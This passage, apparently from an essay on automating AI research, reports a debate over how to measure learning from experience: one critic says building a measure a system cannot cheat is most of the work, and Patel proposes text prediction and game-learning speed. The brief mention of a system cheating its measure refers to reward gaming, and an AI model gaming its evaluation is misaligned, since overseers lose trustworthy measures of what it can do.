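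The third step requires a good measure of learning from experience. The critic Cindy Wu objected that turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can't cheat is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answered that such measures exist, including how well a model predicts new text and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Both are quick to check, but neither shows whether an agent would be better at a job after six months. To find that out, automated researchers would have to wait six months for each result or build a convincing simulation of the job. But they wouldn't need to simulate every job, since a learning method that worked on a varied sample might well work on the rest.
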